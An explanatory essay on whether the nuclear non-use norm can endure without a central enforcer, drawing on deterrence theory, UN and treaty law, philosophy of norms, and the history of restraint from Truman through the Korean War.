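# Can agreement on catastrophic-risk norms, such as nuclear non-use, last without a central enforcer?

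## What does it mean for nuclear non-use to be a norm without an enforcer?

Nuclear non-use is the practice among nuclear-armed states of not detonating their weapons in war. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. The term does not cover tests, of which there have been more than two thousand, or threats, which several states make as standing policy.

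A lack of weapons cannot explain the record of non-use. Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These estimates have become harder to make since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired and the two countries' official declarations under it ended.

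Many scholars credit nuclear non-use at least partly to a norm, meaning a shared rule about what ought to be done, which people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to condemn breaches. Others think fear of the consequences is enough to explain it. The main dispute in the field is whether the norm prevents any use that fear alone would not, and this is hard to settle because both explanations predict that nobody uses the weapons.

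### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected loss exceed its expected gain. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government values the gain from an attack at 10 units, thinks retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, and puts the chance of retaliation at one in twenty. The expected loss is 50, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If the chance falls to one in two hundred, the expected loss is 5, and the attack becomes worthwhile. A threat's effect therefore depends on its credibility, which is how likely the other side thinks the threatener is to carry it out. Because nuclear retaliation is so destructive, even a modest probability of it can deter an attack.

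An attacker could lower that probability by destroying the victim's weapons before they are launched. Nuclear-armed states therefore spend heavily on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. They put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, on trucks that move around, or in hardened silos. Some also build early-warning systems so that they can launch before the incoming warheads land. China has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that most of its roughly 620 warheads are still in storage, but that it may have placed up to 34 with operational forces. They think China appears to be doing this, and developing an early-warning system, to strengthen its second-strike capability.

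Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two rivals can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, judged American forces partly by whether they could inflict "assured destruction" on the Soviet Union after a surprise attack. Donald Brennan, a strategist who disliked the idea, added "mutual", which produced the acronym MAD.

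Mutual assured destruction is a situation, not an agreement, so it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other or to think that nuclear use is wrong. Each must be able to tell who attacked it, care about its own survival, and believe that the other would retaliate. That last belief is less secure than it looks, because a government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying someone else's. It therefore has to convince its enemy in advance that it would retaliate anyway.

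The arrangement also protects only some states. *The status of the TPNW* (2026), from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks governments' positions on nuclear weapons, counts 197 states. Nine have nuclear weapons, and another 33 are "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's promise to retaliate on their behalf. Mutual assured destruction gives an attacker no reason to spare the other 155. Other consequences might, such as angering allies or drawing in a rival, and so might a norm.

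### Why no authority can compel restraint

On paper, the United Nations Security Council has the power to punish aggression. Under the UN Charter, member states promise to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another. The fifteen-member Council decides whether there has been a breach of the peace, and can then order sanctions, such as cutting off trade and communications. If it thinks those inadequate, it can take military action "by air, sea, or land forces". All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions.

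The difficulty lies in the Security Council's voting rules. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that abstains lets the decision through. All five have nuclear weapons, and according to the United Nations' guide *Voting System*, all five have used the veto.

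The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member that used a nuclear weapon could therefore veto sanctions against itself. It could also block its own expulsion, since the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Council recommends it. The Assembly can condemn and recommend without the Council's consent, but it cannot order states to act.

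Delegates signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and did not design the Security Council with nuclear weapons in mind. The five permanent members got their position for helping to found the organisation. The drafters also expected member states to provide troops to the Council through special agreements. No state ever concluded one, so the Council has no army and depends on governments willing to lend troops.

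India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have no veto, so the Security Council can act against them if none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The Council has passed repeated resolutions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, but North Korea has kept both. Even under a different voting rule, any coalition that tried to force a nuclear-armed state to comply would face nuclear retaliation, so the weapons also deter enforcement.

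A central enforcer here means a single authority that all parties are subject to and none can veto. No such authority exists, so the parties punish offenders themselves through retaliation, sanctions, exclusion or damage to their reputation. A norm without a central enforcer may still have plenty of punishment behind it, but no one has the job of carrying it out.

### What states have promised

Two global treaties deal with nuclear weapons in general. The older and larger, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA), opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. None of its eleven articles bans the use of nuclear weapons, though its preamble recalls the UN Charter's general ban on force. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967,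 which covers the same five countries that hold a veto in the UN Security Council. Those five promise not to hand the weapons on or help others build them. The rest promise not to acquire them, and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never have, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, records that North Korea joined in 1985 and withdrew in 2003. Sources differ on whether that withdrawal counts, so the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea. The nuclear-armed states outside the treaty could join only as non-nuclear states, which would mean giving up their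 arsenals, because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off for recognized nuclear-weapon states.

Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is legally easy, because a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. In September 2026, after months of war with the United States and Israel, a senior Iranian security official said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on US behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

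The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty or TPNW, goes much further. It was adopted in 2017 and took effect on 22 January 2021. Its text, as given in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report.

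The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the only global treaty that forbids nuclear use, but it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, and neither has any of the 33 umbrella states. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* concedes that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself, but argues that it can strengthen the legal and political norm against their use. The effect would be indirect, with governments that lack nuclear weapons making it more embarrassing for nuclear-armed governments to use them.

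The ban treaty's parties closed their conference on 4 December 2026 with a joint declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Nuclear-armed governments and their allies regard deterrence as the reason the weapons have stayed unused. Both sides say they want no nuclear war, but they disagree about what has prevented one.

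Nuclear-armed states have made some narrower promises about use. By ratifying a protocol to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, all five NPT nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against its members, though several attached conditions. A no-first-use pledge is broader in that it covers every country. The state promises not to use nuclear weapons unless somebody else uses them first. China has made this pledge since its first test in 1964. India adopted one too, but reserves the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan all keep the option of using them first.

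No-first-use pledges are easy to make and nearly impossible to verify, since a missile meant for retaliation works just as well in a first strike. They are also easy to drop. The Soviet Union adopted no-first-use in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993. It has also proved difficult to include the idea in a document that many governments will accept. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the opening draft of the final text at the NPT's review conference in May 2026 referred to no first use, but that the reference was gone by the fourth revision. The maxim that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" remained in the draft, but the conference ended without adopting any text.

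Scholars use the term "nuclear taboo" for the claimed norm that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, whatever the military advantage. A no-first-use pledge is weaker, because a government can keep it and still plan nuclear retaliation against an enemy's cities.

### Agreement, restraint and enforcement

Discussions of nuclear non-use often conflate three things: whether people agree that use is wrong, whether they refrain from it, and whether anyone makes them refrain. These don't always occur together. Governments can agree to a rule, or at least profess to, without following it. Nearly all have accepted the UN Charter's ban on force, yet some still invade their neighbours, as Russia flagrantly did in Ukraine in 2022. Two hostile states facing mutual assured destruction may both refrain completely while each privately thinks a strike would be justified if it could get away with it.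 Enforcement can also produce compliance without agreement, as when a tax office collects from people who think the tax unjust.

The 81-year record of non-use is evidence of restraint, but on its own it is very little evidence of agreement, since governments acting out of fear would have left the same record as governments acting on principle. Membership of the ban treaty is evidence of agreement, but only among governments that have no nuclear weapons to use. The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto enforcement against themselves, but it remains unclear how much the threat of retaliation, or of becoming an outcast, restrains them instead.

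Agreement can also vary in strength. Consensus, as used here, requires people to agree that an act is ruled out and to know that the others agree, but not to share the same reasons. A pacifist may reject nuclear use as mass murder, a general because it would wreck the ground his troops need, and a diplomat because it would end an alliance. All three can belong to one consensus, though it might not survive a case in which the general's reason no longer applied.

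The word "society" also causes confusion, because it can mean either a country or the society of states. A country has a government, with courts and police that can punish people who break the rules. The society of states has no government above it. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only the absence of a common ruler, not chaos. The claim that a norm against murder lasts because the police enforce it is about a country. The comparison fails for nuclear weapons because the possible offender is a government, and the police work for it.

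The same ambiguity affects what counts as evidence that "society" rejects nuclear use. An opinion poll of Americans measures views in one country, which matter for nuclear policy only so far as they sway the president, who alone can order an American launch. The governments of 101 states have signed or joined the ban treaty, but many of their citizens may never have heard of it.

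## How does agreement on a norm differ from being deterred by its cost?

Most people never rob a bank, some because they think robbery is wrong and others because they expect the police to catch them. Economists and legal philosophers have studied that difference for decades, and much of their work applies to governments with nuclear weapons.

### Refraining because of the cost

The standard cost account comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is how well an outcome satisfies the person, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

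Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of suffering it, and U the function that turns money into utility. Then

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the expected payoff from offending is Y − pf, the gain minus the probability of punishment times its size. If not offending is worth nothing, the person offends when Y is larger than pf.

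The government in the earlier example would gain 10 units from a nuclear strike and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated, so it expects to gain from striking only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. Above that, it refrains. The strike would kill the same number of people in either case, and the decision changes only because the government's estimate of the danger to itself has changed.

Becker also showed that whether the probability or the size of a punishment matters more depends on a person's attitude to risk. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 and a 20% chance of losing 100 both have an expected loss of 20, but someone who dislikes risk will fear the first more, and someone who enjoys risk will fear the second more. Judges had long observed that certain punishment deters criminals better than severe punishment does, and Becker pointed out that, if they are right, criminals on balance enjoy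 risk. Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case of a rare, huge loss, so the expected loss understates a cautious government's reason to refrain and overstates a reckless government's.

His model leaves some room for morality. Besides probability and punishment, his equation for the number of offences has a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he noted that education might make people more law-abiding. An economist can therefore treat a norm as one more cost. If the government in the example would also feel shame equivalent to a loss of 15 units, it would turn down a strike worth 10 even if nobody could retaliate.

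Nobody can observe the moral cost of 15, so an economist who picks that number after seeing a decision can explain any decision. The idea is testable only because the moral cost should stay the same when the chance of retaliation changes, while the expected cost of retaliation should change.

### Refraining because of a rule

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that no combination of orders, habits and threats could add up to a rule. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to. "Obliged" mostly describes the victim's beliefs and motives, that he feared harm and acted to avoid it. Hart added that the harm must not be trivial and that the victim must have some reason to think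 the gunman would carry out the threat. These conditions match Becker's f and p. A state that refrains from a nuclear strike only because it fears retaliation is in the victim's position.

An obligation doesn't depend on fear of punishment. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he is sure that nobody would catch him, and whether or not he turns up. Some earlier theorists, including John Austin, had tried to define an obligation as the likelihood of suffering for disobedience. Hart replied that it makes sense to say that a man who has bribed the police has a duty to serve and no chance of punishment. He also thought that the definition left out the main thing about rules. People who accept a rule expect a hostile reaction to a breach, and they also think that the breach justifies it. After a nuclear attack, other governments might cut off trade with the attacker simply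 to protect themselves. If they held a norm against nuclear use, they would also think that the attacker deserved the loss of trade.

For Hart, a rule can impose an obligation without a police force if people insist on conformity and put serious pressure on those who deviate. That pressure may be only general hostility or criticism, or even the offender's own guilt. Hart did concede that within a national legal system, talking about obligations would have little point if offenders usually went unpunished. This concession is awkward for nuclear non-use, because no state has broken the rule since 1945, so nobody has seen whether punishment would follow.

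Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that for Hart, accepting a rule means intending to follow it, criticising people who break it, letting others criticise them too, and using words like "ought" and "wrong" in doing so. This doesn't require moral agreement, since people can accept a rule out of respect for tradition, a wish to fit in, or long-term self-interest. A government could therefore accept the norm against nuclear use because it has calculated that the norm makes the world safer. Unlike a government that is merely afraid of the consequences of breaking the norm, it wouldn't redo the calculation in every crisis.

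A rule also differs from a habit. Most families in a town may eat dinner at seven, but nobody criticises a family that eats at nine. Shapiro explains that, for Hart, a social rule exists only where people criticise deviations and regard that criticism as legitimate. Eighty-one years without nuclear use could in principle be a habit. Whether it is a rule depends on how governments would respond to a breach.

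Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, drew a similar distinction between prices and sanctions in his article "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which is summarized in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* (1985). A price is what someone pays for doing what is permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. With prices, a little more of a good costs a little more money, and many buyers respond to a small change in price. A sanction makes the cost of an act jump at the line between the permitted and the forbidden. Few people are nearly indifferent between obeying and breaking a rule, so a moderate change in the penalty affects few of them, while moving the line affects many. Sanctions also usually depend on the offender's state of mind, while prices depend only on the harm.

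In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) explains that pricing an act and prohibiting it leave the decision to different parties. If the law lets a company cause a nuisance so long as it compensates the neighbours, the company decides whether to go ahead. If the law prohibits an act, the group's judgement of right and wrong overrides the individual's freedom. The amounts differ too. Compensation should cover the victim's loss, while punishment should take away more than the offender's gain. If nuclear use had only a price, a state that destroyed a foreign city and then lost one of its own would owe nothing more. Few people would see it that way, which suggests that most of us think of nuclear use as forbidden and not just very expensive.

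Cooter's jump in cost does not prove moral agreement, though. If the chance of retaliation is 50% and the loss is 1,000, the expected loss is 500. A government that stands to gain 10 will refrain even if the chance halves. Its steady restraint comes entirely from the size of the threat, though it looks like principle from the outside.

### Norms as shared expectations

A government that accepts a rule may still want to know whether its rivals accept it. The philosopher David Lewis put expectations about other people at the centre of his account of conventions, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people want to match one another and there are several ways to do it. Some groups greet each other by shaking hands and others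 by bowing, and either works if everyone in the group does the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the account into six conditions, and driving on the left in Britain meets all of them. Everyone drives on the left. Everyone believes that the others do, and this belief gives each driver a reason to do the same. People would rather everyone drove on the left than nearly everyone. Driving on the right would also have worked. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

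Nuclear non-use fits some of these conditions badly. A government might gain a great deal by being the only one to use a nuclear weapon, whereas a British driver gains nothing by being the only one on the right. Restraint is also not an arbitrary choice between equally good options. Lewis's account is a better fit for where governments draw the line. They could have agreed to avoid explosions above a certain size, or any attack on cities, but in practice they have distinguished nuclear from conventional weapons. That distinction is useful partly because everyone already expects everyone else to notice it.

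The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms covers cases in which people are tempted to break the rule. She argues that people follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Someone with a purely moral conviction needs neither belief, so a pacifist president would refuse to launch nuclear weapons even if everybody else was launching them. A president who follows a social norm might stop refusing after seeing another state use a nuclear weapon without consequences, even if the risk of retaliation had stayed the same.

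Some models of norms leave out the idea that people ought to follow them. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, count a norm as established when the great majority of two populations with different preferences behave in the same way. One of the games they study is the stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect. Suppose a player gets 4 when both cooperate, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Within a single population, cooperation then spreads if more than half of the players start out cooperating, and otherwise it dies out. If defecting against a cooperator is worth only 2, the threshold falls to a third. The model assumes many players who imitate whoever is doing well, so it describes nine nuclear-armed governments poorly. But it shows that a pattern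 of behavior can depend on expectations about others without anybody thinking that it is right.

### Five reasons not to use a nuclear weapon

In *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), the political scientists Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin argue that research on nuclear non-use has relied on too crude a contrast between reason and morality. Many of the recent studies they review use surveys or war games to set fear of retaliation against moral restraint. They argue that each side of this contrast contains different mechanisms, which can have opposite effects.

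Deterrence works through both cost and credibility. Some theorists, such as Kenneth Waltz, think cost is enough. Waltz held that a nuclear war would do so much damage that even the possibility of retaliation would stop any sensible government. Others, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, worried about whether an enemy would believe the threat. When the Eisenhower administration threatened massive retaliation against aggression in the 1950s, critics replied that the threat was terrible but hard to believe, because carrying it out might be suicidal. American planners then developed smaller options that a president might actually choose.

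Cost and credibility can partly replace each other. Goddard and Larkin cite Robert Powell's argument that the higher the cost of war, the less credible a threat must be to deter. In the worked example, a loss of 1,000 deters at any probability above 1%, while a loss of 100 deters only above 10%.

Moral opposition to nuclear use can rest on the nuclear taboo, which is an objection to the weapon itself, or on concern for the civilians it usually harms. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require that unintended civilian deaths be proportionate to a necessary military objective. Most uses of large nuclear weapons would break these rules, so the two objections usually lead to the same conclusion. They can also lead to different conclusions. After the First World War, defenders of chemical weapons argued that gas killed fewer people than high explosives, but this did not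 make gas acceptable, partly because people associated it with poison.

Scholars disagree about whether the nuclear taboo can have exceptions. Harald Müller argues that a taboo with exceptions isn't a taboo. Alexander Montgomery and Charli Carpenter compare it to the taboo on killing, which most people hold even though they would allow killing in self-defence. On their view, a government might break the nuclear taboo when its survival is at stake without showing that the taboo never existed.

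Goddard and Larkin add norm contestation to these four mechanisms, meaning argument over what a norm requires or which of several norms applies. Leaders also believe in defending their country, keeping promises to allies and sparing civilians, and they can appeal to one of these norms against another. They may dispute only whether a norm covers the case at hand, or they may attack the norm itself. Goddard and Larkin point to assassination as a precedent. Governments had long treated it as off limits, but once drones allowed them to kill individuals from a distance, American officials defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared bystanders.

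### What precise, low-yield weapons change

Newer nuclear weapons help tell these mechanisms apart because they change the expected damage while still being nuclear. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead, equal to 300,000 tons of TNT. Half of these missiles would land within about 120 to 200 metres of the target. The American B61-12 bomb can be set to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and half of these bombs may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a strike on China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precise weapons might kill as few as 700. The estimate assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which reduces fallout. Goddard and Larkin stress that "precise" is relative, since any nuclear weapon would kill a great many people in a city, and fire and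 radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

| Mechanism | What holds a leader back | What the new weapons change | Effect on the chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would do unbearable damage | Leaders expect less damage | Higher |
| Credibility | The enemy would really retaliate | A threat to answer a small strike in kind is easier to believe | Lower |
| Taboo | Any nuclear use is wrong | Nothing that matters morally | Little changed, perhaps lower |
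| Protection of civilians | Too many civilians would die | Leaders expect fewer civilian deaths | Higher |
| Contestation | Opponents of use are winning the argument | Supporters gain a new argument | Depends on who persuades whom |

If a government expects retaliation to be smaller, the loss it would suffer, f, falls, but it may also think retaliation is more likely, which raises p. Suppose precise weapons cut f from 1,000 units to 50, and a strike is worth 10. If p rises from 2% to 10%, the expected loss falls from 20 to 5, and the government gains by striking. If p rises to 50%, the expected loss is 25, and the government refrains. The effect of the new weapons therefore depends on whether p rises by a larger factor than f falls, and nobody can measure either with any confidence.

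A small strike may also lead to a large war. A 1% chance of escalation to a loss of 1,000 would add 10 units to the expected loss, which is enough to deter the strike in both cases. American defence officials have emphasised credibility. Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, thought the most likely nuclear attack was a limited one, and Jim Mattis argued in 2018 that the United States needed to be able to respond in kind. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said in a 2017 interview that real precision could make the weapons more usable.

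Very accurate weapons can also create a new reason to strike first. A government might hope to destroy all its enemy's missiles at once, and the enemy might launch first for fear of losing them. Several scholars who favour precise weapons therefore want the United States to promise not to strike first.

People who hold the nuclear taboo see no moral difference between small and large nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist whose work did much to establish the idea of the taboo, says it covers even "small" ones. But size matters a great deal to people whose concern is civilians. Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner have argued that the United States could deliver its lowest-yield weapons accurately enough to comply with the laws of war. If they are right, the rule that protects civilians no longer prohibits every nuclear attack, and a president who cares only about that rule has one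 less reason to refrain.

Disarmament campaigners may have made it easier for their opponents to argue for less destructive, more precise nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban treaty, describes nuclear weapons as the most destructive and indiscriminate ever made. Goddard and Larkin point out that someone can reply that the campaign should then welcome less destructive and less indiscriminate ones. A similar exchange took place in the 1980s, when Catholic bishops condemned deterrence for relying on mass slaughter and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered with a moral case for more precise weapons. People might eventually come to see the important line as the one between precise and imprecise weapons instead of the one between nuclear and conventional weapons.

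This is a good argument against assuming that a treaty or louder condemnation always strengthens a norm. It is less useful for prediction, because Goddard and Larkin say the outcome depends on which side builds the larger coalition but don't offer a way to tell in advance which side will.

### When the norm is itself a cost

A government may refrain from using nuclear weapons because it fears setting a precedent that might make other governments readier to use them later, perhaps against it. Scholars call this "self-deterrence" and usually classify it as a rational motive because the government is protecting itself. But the government fears losing other governments' restraint, and without that restraint there would be no precedent to set.

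Suppose a nuclear strike is worth 10 units to a government and the victim can't retaliate. Ending the record of non-use would raise the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on the government's own country by 0.2 percentage points, and it would lose 1,000 units in such an attack. The expected loss is 2 units a year, or about 40 over 20 years, so the government refrains. A leader who considers only the next four years expects to lose 8 units and strikes. A leader who believes the record will soon end anyway also strikes, because breaking it first adds almost nothing to the danger.

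Fear of disgrace works in a similar way. A president who sees nothing wrong with nuclear weapons may still refrain from using them because voters and allies would be appalled. In Hart's terms, the president is obliged, while the voters believe there is an obligation, so the norm works through people who cannot launch anything. Goddard and Larkin classify this fear as moral restraint, because the expected backlash comes from other people's belief that nobody may use these weapons. In Becker's equation it would be a cost. Both classifications are reasonable, which is one reason the dispute between the two camps has been so hard to settle.

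Larkin and Goddard (2025) go further and argue that deterrence itself depends on shared understandings. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about their research, Goddard says that even the most calculating actor has to work within what others consider legitimate, because acts they regard as illegitimate have consequences. She adds that deterrence can be seen as a moral good, since it prevents nuclear war, and as a moral problem, since it relies on threatening to kill civilians.

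Threats also need a line that both sides recognise. President Kennedy told a meeting on NATO policy in December 1962 that resorting to nuclear weapons meant moving "into a whole new world" in which nobody could prevent escalation. If both governments think this, each will expect even a tiny nuclear explosion to bring a far worse response than a large conventional one. That shared expectation creates the jump in cost that Cooter describes. A rival that saw nuclear weapons as just bigger bombs might cross the line without realising how its enemy would interpret it.

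I don't think this shows that deterrence needs a norm. To be deterred, a government needs accurate beliefs about how its enemy would react if it crossed a line, but it doesn't need to agree that crossing the line is wrong. Shared understandings make threats clearer, and so less likely to fail by accident, but even without them, governments would still fear losing their cities.

### How to tell the accounts apart

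One test is to look at cases where retaliation is impossible. If the probability of retaliation is zero, the threat of it cannot explain restraint, however destructive it would be. A war against a country without nuclear weapons comes close, provided that no nuclear-armed ally would retaliate on its behalf. But the attacker could still hold back for fear of setting a precedent or being disgraced, so restraint in such a war is evidence that the victim did not deter the attacker, but not yet evidence of moral conviction.

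The strike must also offer a large military gain. A government that declines to drop a nuclear bomb on scattered guerrillas may think that it would miss most of them. A government that expected 15 units of shame and no retaliation would refuse a strike worth 10 units but accept one worth 30, while a government with an absolute taboo would refuse both. A big enough gain can therefore separate a strong norm from a weak one, though a government that would use nuclear weapons only to save itself may still hold the conditional kind of taboo that Montgomery and Carpenter describe.

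Researchers can separate the nuclear taboo from concern for civilians by varying expected civilian deaths while keeping the military gain and the risk of retaliation the same. A leader who objects only to killing civilians might accept a nuclear strike on a ship far out at sea but refuse one on a port, while a leader who holds the taboo would refuse both. Survey researchers have used this method, sometimes with scenarios in which a nuclear strike kills no more civilians than a conventional one.

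Reactions to a breach would provide evidence, which the record of non-use can't, of whether states agreed with the norm or were only deterred. If the attacker claimed that it had acted in self-defence, or that its weapon was precise, it would be conceding that there was a rule to answer to. If other governments accepted the excuse, the rule would have changed. Cooter's point about states of mind suggests that they should also react differently to an accidental launch and a deliberate one. But a deliberate launch is also stronger evidence that the attacker will strike again, so fear could also explain the difference.

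The test closest to Hart's own argument is to suppose that a government could use the weapon in secret. If nobody could ever find out who had used it, the government wouldn't have to fear retaliation, sanctions or disgrace, but it would still have an obligation not to use it. The explosion might still set a precedent, unless nobody noticed that it was nuclear. In practice a government can't count on hiding a nuclear explosion, so the test is only a thought experiment.

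A more practical use of secrecy is to look at what leaders say in private. A president who calls nuclear use barbaric in public may be protecting a reputation, but has less to gain from saying so in a closed meeting. Private talk of cost is weaker evidence against a norm than it looks, since an adviser who finds nuclear use abhorrent may argue from cost to persuade the others in the room.

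## Did a norm or fear of retaliation keep nuclear weapons unused after 1945?

Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have fought several wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and some of those wars went badly for the nuclear-armed state. The records of these wars are the best evidence on whether a norm or fear of retaliation prevented nuclear use, though the enemy often had a nuclear-armed ally that might have retaliated.

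The two best-known accounts of these wars come from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald. Schelling thought that non-use had become a convention. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he argued that each further year without nuclear use made the convention more valuable and harder to break. Tannenwald thinks that the convention also became a moral prohibition. *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) claims only that nobody can explain the overall pattern of non-use without this prohibition, not that it explains most cases.

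### Truman and the first bombs

In 1945 American officials felt little need to justify using the atomic bomb. Tannenwald notes that bombing raids had already flattened whole cities, and that most officials who knew of the project assumed the United States would use the bomb as soon as it was ready. The few who had doubts had to argue for restraint. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed supported the atomic bombings.

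The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that President Harry Truman hardly made a decision to use the atomic bomb. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), a review of Wellerstein's 2025 book, Truman left nearly everything to his subordinates and probably believed that Hiroshima was a military target. The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, citing the horror of killing so many people. For years afterwards he resisted pressure to hand the weapons over to the armed forces.

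Wellerstein believes that if Truman had given the military control of nuclear weapons earlier, the following decades might have been far more destructive. Ross would have liked more evidence of Truman's influence on later presidents. But if Wellerstein is right about the early years, non-use began with Truman's revulsion, before the Soviet Union had a bomb and before there was a tradition of non-use.

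### Korea, 1950 to 1953

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and American troops went to defend the South. The United States then had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier and could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into a harbour. By late summer the Americans and South Koreans held little more than a corner of the country around the port of Pusan. They recovered, but in November a large Chinese army entered the war and drove them back again.

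The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave mostly practical reasons for not using the bomb in Korea. They thought the stockpile too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more, saw few useful targets, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. The State Department worried about opinion abroad. One official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would do political damage even if it achieved no more than ordinary bombs. When Truman let slip at a press conference that he was considering the weapon, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

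Tannenwald argues that the practical objections to using the bomb in Korea partly reflected attitudes toward the weapon. Officers who wanted to use it tended to see plenty of targets, while those who opposed it tended to see none. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, that there were many large targets but that almost no troops had trained for nuclear warfare. Tannenwald traces the lack of training partly to Truman, whose reluctance had slowed planning in the years before the war. That is plausible, but exercises in the autumn of 1951 confirmed that it was also hard to find large groups of enemy troops in time to hit them.

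The most explicit moral statements come from later recollections. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that the air force's chief of staff dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. The general reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

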